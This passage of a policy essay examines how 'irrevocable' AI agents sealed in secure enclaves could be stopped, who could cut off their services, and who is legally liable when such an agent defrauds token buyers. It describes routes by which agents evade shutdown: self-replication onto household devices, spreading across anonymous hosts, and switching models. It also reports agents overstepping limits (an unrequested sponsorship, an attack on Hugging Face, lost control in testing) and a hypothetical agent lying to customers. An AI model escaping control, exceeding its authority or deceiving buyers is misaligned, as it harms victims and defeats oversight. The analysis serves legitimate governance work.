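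The police also couldn't count on the same attack working next year, because chip makers keep repairing the flaws that software can exploit. A government could keep a flaw secret to keep using it against agents, but every hospital and bank that relies on the same chips would then be open to anyone else who found it.

Physical attacks may increase accountability indirectly, through the precautions honest customers take. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by three Intel employees (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), proposes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar for several makers' chips and lets the owner withdraw its endorsement without waiting for the chip maker. Flashbots, whose Teleport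 team helped build tee_hee_he, argues in *Mind the Gap* that relying parties should check the data centre's operator as well as the chip.

These schemes are meant to keep thieves away from enclaves, but they also give a court the name of a company that can switch the machine off. People who build irrevocable agents can spread an agent over many machines to make it harder to override, but if anonymous people own those machines, each owner may be able to rob it. A guarded data centre with a named owner protects the agent's key better, but its owner will probably obey a court order.

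A builder who wants to attract careful depositors may therefore have to use a host that a court can find, but a fraudster whose buyers check nothing does not face that pressure.

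## Which outside services an agent depends on, and who can cut them off

An irrevocable agent still buys most of what it needs from companies, and each of them can refuse to serve it. They don't need to read anything inside the enclave, which would take a working attack and access to the right machine. A service whose provider can refuse the agent is a chokepoint. The agent in the invented fraud depends on a model subscription, a rented machine, a dollar stablecoin, a social media account and at least one company that passes its transactions to the blockchain. Chip makers are a weaker chokepoint, because an agent can keep running after they revoke its machine's certificate.

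### Model providers

In early 2026, people launched large numbers of agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files and accounts. Many of the agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As the agents spread in February, commentators observed that Anthropic and OpenAI held a kill switch, because most of the agents ran on their models. If the companies refused the agents' requests, the programs would keep running but would have no model to choose their next action.

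Model companies ban customers, so they might have had to act against thousands of accounts, instead of more than a million, to cut off the agents on Moltbook. By 5 February, more than 1.6 million agents had registered there, but Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or about 94 agents per owner. One researcher, Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million users. If the total includes that million, the rest come to about 35 per owner. The counts of registrations and owners don't show how many agents were running, or on which models.

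A provider's refusal takes effect at the agent's next request. An agent that posts every half hour, as tee_hee_he did, would stop posting within 30 minutes. Identifying the agent takes longer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents, even though it was running the models itself. A provider can usually act under its own terms of service without a court order, but someone has to help it identify the agent's requests. This is harder if the requests pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, because the model company may see only the intermediary.

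If the provider closed the fraudulent agent's subscription, the false advertising would stop, but the buyers would get nothing back. After a cutoff like this, the operator of an ordinary agent can connect it to another model in minutes. An irrevocable agent has no operator, so it could switch models only if its deployer had written that ability into its code before sealing it. Otherwise, the seal would prevent anyone, including the deployer, from reconnecting it.

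Closing the subscription is also easier to undo than cutting the power. The program stays in the enclave with its key and memory intact, so a provider that made a mistake can restore the service.

The kill switch doesn't work on open-weight models. In 2026 the best open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, so an agent that had to switch to one would probably do worse at long or difficult tasks. But an agent only needs a model good enough for its purpose. Writing false posts about a business is much easier than running a business, so the gap in ability protects the public least against simple frauds.

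### Models that may not need a data centre

Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026 looked at whether an AI model could do without either a model company or a host. Its researchers tested whether models could find poorly secured devices on the internet, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, copy themselves onto them and continue from there without human help.

According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could carry out parts of self-replication but struggled to complete it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

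Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that a small model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. It also reports that Anthropic cautioned that the experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The forecast extrapolates from a trend, and the complete runs took place under easier conditions than an agent would face outside a laboratory. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

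If Anthropic is right, the two chokepoints that can halt an agent would matter much less. Millions of people could each switch off one copy, but most wouldn't know they had one. Anthropic expects the copies to spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double in number. If they doubled every three days, owners would have to remove half of all copies every three days to keep the number steady.

Such an agent would be hard to halt, but it would have more trouble protecting its money. A television box is unlikely to offer an enclave that outsiders can check, so the device's owner or an intruder might be able to read a wallet key stored there and take the funds.

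### Machine hosts and compute networks

A host can stop everything on its machine within seconds, under its own terms or a court order, but investigators have to find the machine first. The Vanguard USA's *DOJ Seizes $1.2B From Binance Theft, Disrupts FaceStealer* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department announced in November 2026 that it had seized cloud infrastructure from North Korean hackers. The hackers had used it in a scheme called FaceStealer, tricking people into installing harmful software during fake video meetings. The scheme had taken more than $400 million over the previous 18 months. Seizing servers is a practical remedy, but in this case it came after most of the harm, and some of the delay may have been the time needed to identify the machines.

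An agent that loses its host may be able to rent another. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on tasks that an agent would need to master to copy itself. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best of them were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a hosting company's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. These results are about a year old, and models have improved quickly since then. An agent also doesn't need these skills if its deployer has arranged for a network to restart it elsewhere.

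A host has strong control over an agent that keeps its only key on one machine, but weak control over an agent whose key service will release the key to many machines. On a network of independent owners, each owner controls only their own machine, so someone who wants to stop the agent has to persuade every owner whose machine could run it to refuse, or persuade the key service to withhold the key.

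Hosts may get better tools for containing agents. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform, announced by Nvidia on 28 September 2026, that confines each agent to a sealed-off part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. This should help companies control their own agents. Someone launching an irrevocable agent has no reason to use the platform, so it would matter here only if hosts required customers to use it.

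### Stablecoin issuers

The best evidence of how quickly issuers can act comes from the theft of about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Hackers took most of it in about 20 minutes, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the response times measured by TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments.

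| Time (UTC) | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | The hackers | The main theft began |
| 21:01 | Tether | 971.1 million of its dollar token, USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle | 823 million of its dollar token, USDC |
| 22:01 | Ripple | 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08 the next day | Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own token, together worth about $30 million |

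Further freezes by Tether brought the total frozen to about $2.7 billion by 00:30, or 42% of the stolen funds. The hackers still held ether and bitcoin worth about $2.4 billion.

*Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (The Paypers, 2026) reports Tether's claim that it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident. By TRM's count, Tether's first large freeze covered less than $1 billion and came 37 minutes after the main transfer and 56 minutes after the theft began. Even on TRM's figures, a private company froze almost $1 billion within an hour, faster than most courts could open a case.

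An issuer can freeze a stablecoin balance because the balance is an entry in the issuer's own smart contract. The contract keeps a list of addresses and blocks transfers out of them. The issuer can add an address to the list with one transaction, without the owner's key. Ether has no issuer to keep such a list, and neither does bitcoin, as IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* explains. Ripple could freeze its dollar token that night, but not $296 million in XRP, a currency closely associated with the company.

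The Arbitrum case is a partial exception. Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council used emergency powers to move the hackers' ether without their signature. If the fraudulent agent kept its $100,000 of ether on Arbitrum, the council could move that too. On Ethereum itself, no committee has that power, and users are very unlikely to rewrite the ledger over $100,000.

A victim's chance of recovering money therefore depends heavily on which tokens the thief holds. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of it in ether, and some weeks later companies had frozen only about 3% of it. Novaknown attributes the difference between the two cases to the mix of tokens, not to a better response.

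### How a freeze would work for the 500 buyers

Issuers do act on sums as small as the buyers' $400,000, tiny though it is compared with Binance's losses. By 31 October 2026, Tether had helped US agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about 1.6 billion USDT, according to The Paypers. That averages about $446,000 a wallet, and many must have held less, since a few very large wallets probably raise the average. Freezes can also be precise. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports that on 9 November, Tether froze the five addresses in a single Ethereum block.

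The buyers would first have to get the issuer's attention. Tether works mainly with law enforcement, and reports cooperating with more than 360 agencies in 73 countries. Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* describes two partnerships that handled such requests. The first, T3, carried out some freezes within 24 hours of a police request, but Bloomberg reported that it closed in August 2026 after slow responses and poor coordination. Its replacement, which started on 12 November, also takes requests from law enforcement, and its launch announcement set no target for response time. The buyers would therefore have to convince the police of the fraud before the police would request a freeze.

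A stablecoin issuer can freeze funds before any formal decision. In April 2026, Tether froze more than $344 million on information from the US Treasury's sanctions office and law enforcement, and the office put the addresses on its sanctions list the next day. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, claims its freezes come four weeks before such listings on average, according to CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* (2026). An early freeze is more likely to stop the money before it moves, but it also means people can lose access to their savings before any court or agency has given a public reason. That would worry a dissident whose government had Tether's cooperation.

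The fraudulent agent could also exchange its stablecoin for ether before the buyers finished reporting the fraud to the police, and a freeze would then recover nothing. The Binance hackers sold about 325 million USDT for ether and accepted a price more than 10% worse than the market's.

An issuer also has to know which addresses to block. In September 2026, Democratic staff on a US Senate subcommittee reported that 84% of 846 wallets linked to Iran dealt almost entirely in USDT. Ardoino replied that Iran-linked volumes had fallen 94% since 2023. CoinGape treats TRM figures as support for him, because they show USDT's share of activity in Iran-linked wallets falling from 67% in 2025 to 14% by August 2026. That drop doesn't confirm that total activity fell, because the same people could have moved to other tokens.

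A freeze stops the money from moving, but someone still has to return it. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and that about 1.2 billion of it, roughly 17%, has gone back to owners and law enforcement. This share is a poor measure of how victims fare, because some of the frozen money belonged to sanctioned organisations with nobody to repay, and the Binance money had been frozen only days earlier. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that two weeks after the theft, the Justice Department got court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money. That was less than half of what companies had frozen. The case had the US government's full attention, so the 500 buyers will probably wait longer.

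If the freeze succeeded, the buyers could eventually share the $400,000, but the agent would still hold $100,000 in ether. At $50 a day, that would pay for about five and a half years of hosting and model calls, if its suppliers accepted ether or the agent could exchange it.

### Exchanges and decentralised trading services

Exchanges convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and usually check their customers' identities. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that, according to Ari Redbord of TRM, recovering more of the Binance money depended on finding it at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it.

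An agent that pays all its bills in cryptocurrency may never need an exchange, so this chokepoint mainly affects people. If the fraudulent agent's code sends part of its income to the deployer, and the deployer tries to convert the money to dollars, the exchange might have the deployer's name and passport on file. The other chokepoints are less likely to have this information.

Exchanges sometimes can't act until money has arrived. The journalists' consortium ICIJ asked Binance about its dealings with Huione Group, which the US government had identified as a money-laundering risk. Binance said that the technology didn't allow it to block deposits, but that it could investigate customers who received them. It didn't say whether it had frozen any funds or closed any accounts.

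Stolen money is harder to block when it moves quickly. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that, after the theft, the tracing company Elliptic found the hackers had made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, money could pass through 3,456 wallets in the 24 hours that a quick police request might take. An exchange that checked a wallet in the morning could find stolen money in it by the afternoon. Elliptic's co-founder thought that people were supervising the software and that it probably wasn't an AI agent, so even an agent with little intelligence could use this method.

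Decentralised trading services, which swap tokens through smart contracts, are less consistent. Several told the FBI's investigators or the public that they couldn't stop anyone's transactions. But Aave, a lending service, froze its affected markets after the hackers had used it to borrow about 19,760 ether. Such a service can refuse a transaction only if its developers kept a way to intervene, whether or not it calls itself decentralised.

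### Gateways to blockchains

Most software that uses a blockchain sends its transactions through a company that runs a computer on the network, known as an RPC node. If the company refused transactions from the fraudulent agent's address, the agent could no longer spend its ether through that company, even though nobody can freeze the ether itself.

The FBI has asked gateways to block specific addresses. On 31 October 2026, two days after the Binance theft, it published a list of the hackers' addresses and urged node operators, exchanges and others to block them, according to ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026). After the Bybit theft, the FBI took about five days to publish *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), and by then the hackers had spread some of the money over thousands of addresses.

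Both were requests, and ignoring them wasn't illegal. A government can go further and forbid dealings with particular addresses, or with a whole protocol, as the US did with Tornado Cash. A gateway that serves American customers would then have a strong reason to comply.

But the agent can replace a gateway more easily than almost anything else it uses, because many companies in many countries offer the same service and anyone can run a node. The agent can also send its ether to a new address that isn't on the blocklist. Blocking would work only if nearly all gateways cooperated and kept their lists up to date. That would raise a larger worry, because whoever wrote the list could shut anyone out of the network.

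### Social platforms, domains and email

The fraudulent agent found its buyers on social media, so suspending its account there would protect future victims more than freezing its wallet would. The platform can act under its own rules, and the buyers can report the account by name without knowing anything about the deployer.

Replacement accounts are easy to get where platforms don't check who is opening them. Nagli, for example, registered a million on Moltbook. Fraudsters may use stolen accounts instead of new ones, as in the FaceStealer scheme, where hackers invited people to meetings from accounts they had stolen from earlier victims. A stolen account's contacts already trust it, and a platform that suspends it also punishes its real owner.

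If the agent advertised its false business on a website, it would also need a domain name, the address people type to reach the site. The company that registered the name can suspend it, and so can the organisation that runs its ending, such as .com. A court may find it easier to go through the second, because it is responsible for every name with that ending. After a suspension, the site would disappear for most visitors within a few hours to about a day, as their internet providers' stored records for the name expired. The agent could register another name, but links in old posts would no longer work.

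Closing an agent's email account can also cut it off from other services that send log-in codes and password resets there. The agent might lose access to several of them at once, perhaps much later, when one of them next asks for a code. Agents that don't use email, or that use services that don't require it, avoid this. The email company may also have records of how the account was created, which investigators could request before the account is closed.

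### Which service to approach first

| Service | What refusal stops | How fast it works once the provider acts | What someone has to identify | Can the agent replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | New decisions and posts | At the next request | The customer account | Yes, if its code allows a change |
| Host | Everything on the machine | Seconds | The machine | Yes, if its secrets are stored elsewhere |
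| Stablecoin issuer | Spending the frozen balance | Minutes | The wallet address | It can use other assets but can't recover the frozen ones |
| Exchange | Turning tokens into ordinary money | After the deposit arrives | The account or the wallet address | Often |
| Gateway | Transactions sent through that company | At the next request | The wallet address | Easily |
| Social platform | Advertising to followers | Minutes | The account name | It can open a new account but can't keep its followers |
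| Domain or email provider | The website, or log-ins to other services | Hours or longer | The domain or email address | Usually, under a new name |

At first the buyers know only the agent's wallet address and its social media account. That is enough to contact the stablecoin issuer, which can freeze the money, and the platform, which can suspend the account. The agent can't easily replace the money or the account. The buyers should contact the issuer first, because the agent can move the money at any moment.

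Finding the model provider and the host takes more work, but the blockchain may help. If the agent pays them from its wallet, anyone can see its regular payments, and investigators can ask who owns the receiving addresses. The record remains after a freeze stops the payments.

The model provider is then the better one to approach, because it can silence the agent without risking the only copy of the key. Cutting the power could still be right if the agent was defrauding new people every day and nobody could identify its model provider.

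None of these companies can stop the smart contract from selling worthless tokens, though fewer people will find it once the advertising ends. They also can't pay the buyers the remaining $100,000 in ether.

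## Who is liable under existing law

If the issuer freezes the agent's $400,000 in stablecoin and the buyers get it back, each receives $800 and is still $400 short. A company doesn't owe them the missing $200,000 merely because it could have refused to serve the agent. To recover it, the buyers need someone who is legally liable, within reach and able to pay.

Writers on AI use "liability gap" for three different problems:

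- **Nobody is legally at fault.** Everyone took reasonable care, or the law attaches no liability to what they did.
- **Nobody can find the person at fault.** The law is clear, but there is no name to put on the claim.
- **The person at fault can't pay.** The victims win in court and collect little or nothing.

A stricter liability rule helps when nobody is at fault, but an anonymous deployer can ignore it. Even a deployer who is identified may be unable to pay damages. Most legal scholarship on AI agents is about fault, whereas critics of irrevocable agents worry at least as much about deployers nobody can find.

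### The deployer

A deployer who planned the false claims about a business is liable for fraud, just as if they had posted the claims themselves. Liability is less clear if the deployer told the agent only to make money. Fraud usually requires a person who knew that a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was, and here no person made the statement.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that where liability depends on intention, as it can in copyright, free speech and criminal law, people might escape it by acting through AI programs, which don't have intentions as humans do. They would use objective standards instead, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way. They don't treat the program as the responsible actor.

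Negligence already uses an objective standard. The buyers would have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) finds no general duty of care for people who deploy AI, so courts would have to work out the duty for each kind of use. But Herbosch considers unpredictability a weaker defence than it seems. The exact harm doesn't have to be foreseeable, only the kind of harm, which here is an agent misleading its customers.

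Releasing an agent without an off switch is the most obvious breach. US courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a switch would have cost $2,000, there was a 5% chance of a $600,000 fraud, and using the switch would have saved half the money. The expected saving is 5% of $300,000, or $15,000, which is more than the switch would have cost, so leaving it out was careless. A deployer trying to resist censorship would reply that the switch also weakens the agent's protection, and that the $2,000 leaves this out. It is hard to put a dollar value on that loss.

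The buyers must also show that an off switch would probably have prevented their losses. If 200 of them had bought tokens before anyone noticed the fraud, a switch couldn't have helped them. The lack of a switch would have caused only the other 300 buyers' losses, or $360,000. To recover their losses, the first 200 would have to show that launching the agent was careless in itself, for example because the deployer told it to make money and set no limits on how.

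Another obstacle is that the buyers lost only money. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes restricts claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. Courts are more open to such claims when the loss comes from a false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information its website chatbot gave a customer about a fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision doesn't bind US courts and came from a simple consumer dispute. Still, the case is closer to the invented fraud than most AI cases are, because the harm came from a customer believing something untrue.

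California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend a civil case on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the deployer of the fraudulent agent couldn't defend themselves by saying that the agent chose to lie. But Lee and colleagues stress that the statute is narrow. It doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the victim's share of the blame. It is also untested against a deployer who truthfully says they had given up the power to stop the agent.

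### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the buyers would not have to prove carelessness. US courts apply it to keeping wild animals and to a few activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting. Sealing an agent resembles letting a dangerous animal loose, but the rule for dangerous activities covers physical harm, and the buyers lost money. Courts are also reluctant to extend strict liability. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls this part of the law "moribund". The claim would be more promising against someone who had released an irrevocable agent that operated machinery.

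Employers are also liable without fault for what their employees do in the course of their work. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents by analogy. The analogy needs a principal, the person for whom the agent acts. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, treats identifying that person as a separate problem, since there may be more than one candidate. Control is another difficulty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, discuss a version of the rule in copyright law that requires the defendant to have had the right and ability to supervise. Deployers who have sealed an agent cannot supervise it, so under this version they could avoid liability by giving up control.

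A court could look instead at whether the agent was doing the job it had been given. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares an AI agent that drifts from its user's plan to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for leaving one's work to do something else. The line can be hard to draw. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had asked for access to the event but not for a sponsorship.

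The deployer in the invented fraud would find it harder to make this argument, because making money was what they told the agent to do. A narrower instruction would be a better defence, which gives deployers a reason to set limits before launch. Yao would have courts settle these questions from the log of exchanges between the user and the agent. An irrevocable agent may have no exchanges with its deployer after launch, and the log may be inside the enclave, so the main evidence would be the deployer's original instructions.

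### The developer of the agent's software

The deployer may not have written any of the software. If they launched a copy of a template, as people do with Automaton, the buyers might sue the template's developer for selling a defective product.

In the United States, a product liability claim is weaker than it sounds. Herbosch finds that courts would treat most AI errors as design defects, so victims would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That test is close to negligence, although victims could easily point to an off switch as the alternative. Product liability also consistently excludes purely economic loss, and lawyers still argue about whether software is a product.

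The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, and it treats software as a product however the customer receives it. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Someone who develops an agent for their own business counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for it. A hobbyist who published a free agent template would therefore be exempt, while a company that sold sealed agents based on it would not.

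Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something still within its control, either software or the lack of a necessary safety update. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer who seals an agent and keeps no way to update it could still use the defence.

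The developer would still be liable for defects present at release. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and when deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning. According to the EU Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A victim could argue that an agent that learns from strangers and can't be corrected was defective on the day it started. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a manufacturer could reduce its liability by making a product impossible to repair.

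The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product comes onto the market. The fraudulent agent has enough money to run for about 27 years, so new victims could not bring claims over its original design in the last 17. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. The preamble leaves open who the manufacturer is when a sealed agent changes on its own.

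None of these rules would help the 500 buyers, because the Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not pure economic loss. If the agent had wiped the files on their home computers, they could claim the cost of restoring those files. To recover what they paid for the tokens, they would have to rely on national fraud and negligence law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of those national claims easier to prove, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Countries were also adopting the product rules at different speeds. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its national version, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU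 Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published Irish draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

Agents that were already on the market stay under the previous directive (1985). Jones Day notes that a later update can bring an older product under the new rules, but a sealed agent doesn't get updates. Britain hasn't changed its law, but the Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is consulting until January 2027 on treating software as a product.

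### The model provider

Model companies can usually afford to pay damages, so victims have a good reason to sue them. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 state lawsuit whose claims against OpenAI include negligence and strict liability.

California's suit of 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face relies on two other laws, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people), according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI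 tested models it knew to be dangerous.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California knows whom to sue, and OpenAI can pay, so the case is about fault. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named companies, the penalties would total at most $400,000, so the order to change its practices would matter more. A similar order against the deployer of an irrevocable agent could only prevent another launch.

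The suit also concerns agents that OpenAI was running itself. In the hypothetical fraud, the model company only sold a subscription. Under AB 316 it couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defense, but it could argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool and that the deployer's choices caused the loss. The buyers would have a better case if the company had learned of the fraud and kept answering the agent's requests.

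### The host

The host probably falls outside AB 316, because it didn't develop or modify the AI and arguably didn't use it. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from many claims over what their customers publish. EU law gives hosting companies a similar exemption if they act once they know about illegal content.

The buyers' best argument would again be that the host knew. Under a US rule that Yao discusses, someone who substantially assists another's wrongdoing can be liable for the result. The rule requires a wrongdoer, and a program can't legally be one, so the buyers would first have to show that the deployer did something wrong. With strong enough evidence, they could do this without knowing the deployer's name, but it would be harder.

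Any liability would start when the host knew enough to act. If a buyer sent it convincing proof after 400 people had bought tokens, the host might be liable for the 100 purchases that followed, which total $120,000. A host that cut the power after the first convincing complaint would owe nothing.

### Token holders

Groups sometimes launch or govern agents through a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Under US partnership law, people who carry on a business together for profit as co-owners can be partners even if they never meant to be. Each partner can then be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

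The founders of a crypto trading service handed control of it to token holders in 2021, and the resulting organisation was called Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for running an unregistered trading business. A federal judge in California let the regulator deliver the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. He accepted that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, which the regulator had defined as the token holders who voted. In 2023, after the DAO failed to defend itself, the court imposed a $643,542 penalty on it but didn't decide what any individual voter had to pay.

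Lido DAO runs a service that locks up people's ether to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens, lost money and sued, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. In November 2024 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running the DAO, but dismissed it against a fourth, whose alleged role was too small. At this early stage, the judge decided only whether the claim was plausible, not whether the firms owed Samuels money.

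If ten people had launched the fraudulent agent through a DAO and only one of them had money, the buyers could collect everything from that person. But partnership liability helps less the more completely an agent is sealed, because there is little basis for calling token holders partners if they can't vote and don't share the profits. The 500 buyers' tokens gave them neither votes nor profits, so they are customers. If the tokens had carried votes, the buyers might have had to defend themselves against the claim that they were partners in the fraud.

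### What the main theories assume

Vladeck's essay on driverless cars, *Machines Without Principals* (2014), comes closest to addressing a machine without an operator. He argues that existing law works as long as machines are instruments of people or companies. Once a machine acts on its own and causes harm that no human error explains, he would make the businesses that built it share the cost without proof of fault. This suits a car, whose maker is easy to find and probably insured. But an irrevocable agent may consist of an open-weight model, a free template and a rented machine, whose makers never worked together. Sharing the cost among them would make people pay for a project they had never heard of.

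Herbosch thinks the law needs adjustments, not an overhaul. He would make developers strictly liable for most harm and judge deployers by how much they knew, so a well-informed deployer would face something close to strict liability. On this view, a deployer who deliberately gives up control of an agent should have a heavy duty of care, since they know they won't be able to correct its mistakes. He makes an exception for developers when the harm results from a deployer's informed choice, so the author of a template that clearly warned about sealing it might not have to pay.

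In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that a court can decide whose conduct an AI's acts count as without deciding whether the AI is a legal person, so nobody would need to sue the agent itself. They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional, which Lee and colleagues summarise: how far it went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to trust it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where someone deployed it. An agent that invents a business, keeps selling and hides its memory in an enclave would score highly on most of these. A court could then attribute the lies to the deployer, which would fill the gap in the buyers' fraud claim. The factors are a proposal, and no court has to use them.

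Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standards, a deployer similarly couldn't defend themselves by saying that nobody intended the agent to lie, because the court would ask what a careful person would have done before making the agent irrevocable.

Together, the four theories make a good case that someone can be at fault even when an AI agent has no operator. But they all need a person or company to hold liable. Shruti Rajagopalan therefore argues that the main question is enforcement. In her paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that companies, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no human in that role.

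### Who could pay the missing $200,000

After the freeze, the outcome depends mostly on what the buyers can discover about the deployer.

| The deployer | What stands in the way | Where the $200,000 could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Known, at fault and has $200,000 | Nothing, once the buyers win | The deployer, who pays each buyer $400 |
| Known and at fault but has only $20,000 | The deployer can't pay | $40 a buyer from the deployer; possibly a company that kept serving the agent after a complaint |
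| Known and took reasonable care | Nobody is at fault | Nobody under negligence law; the deployer, if the law imposed strict liability for financial loss |
| Anonymous | Nobody can find the deployer | Possibly a company that kept serving the agent after a complaint, or whoever received the agent's money |

Half of the missing $200,000 is still in the wallet as ether, and the agent has spent the other half. At $50 a day, hosting and model calls for a 60-day fraud would have cost $3,000, which leaves $97,000 for the buyers to trace on the blockchain. If some of it reached an exchange, the buyers may learn who received it. A recipient who took the money as profit may have to return it, but a company that sold the agent ordinary services in good faith would probably keep its fee.

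Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $400, so the buyers would need to sue as a group or persuade a public authority to act for them. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets the state ask a court to restore money that people lost.

The Directive's approach to missing manufacturers could be a model for dealing with anonymous deployers. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the product's distributor, which becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same can apply to some online marketplaces. If this rule covered financial harm from agents, a host would have to know its customer or pay in the customer's place. The host would then have a reason to ask for a name before renting out a machine, even if the law didn't require an agent to register. But the rule could also drive small hosts out of business, or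 lead them to refuse every customer who wanted privacy.

### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

Paying for the remaining losses requires money set aside before the harm. Insurance works best when the deployer is honest and known. If one in 100 comparable agents caused an otherwise uncovered loss of $200,000 each year, an insurer would need about $2,000 a year per agent, plus its own costs. It would probably charge more for an agent that nobody could stop, because a single fault could produce claims for years. An insurer might also require an off switch, which would give deployers who wanted cheaper cover a reason to keep one.

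Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the person who bought them. If the deployer of an AI agent planned a fraud, the insurer might refuse to pay the victims. Lawmakers could require a policy that covers the agent and pays victims directly, whatever the deployer intended. The insurer would then have to recover the money from the deployer. The premiums would be higher, and someone would still have to check that each agent had a policy.

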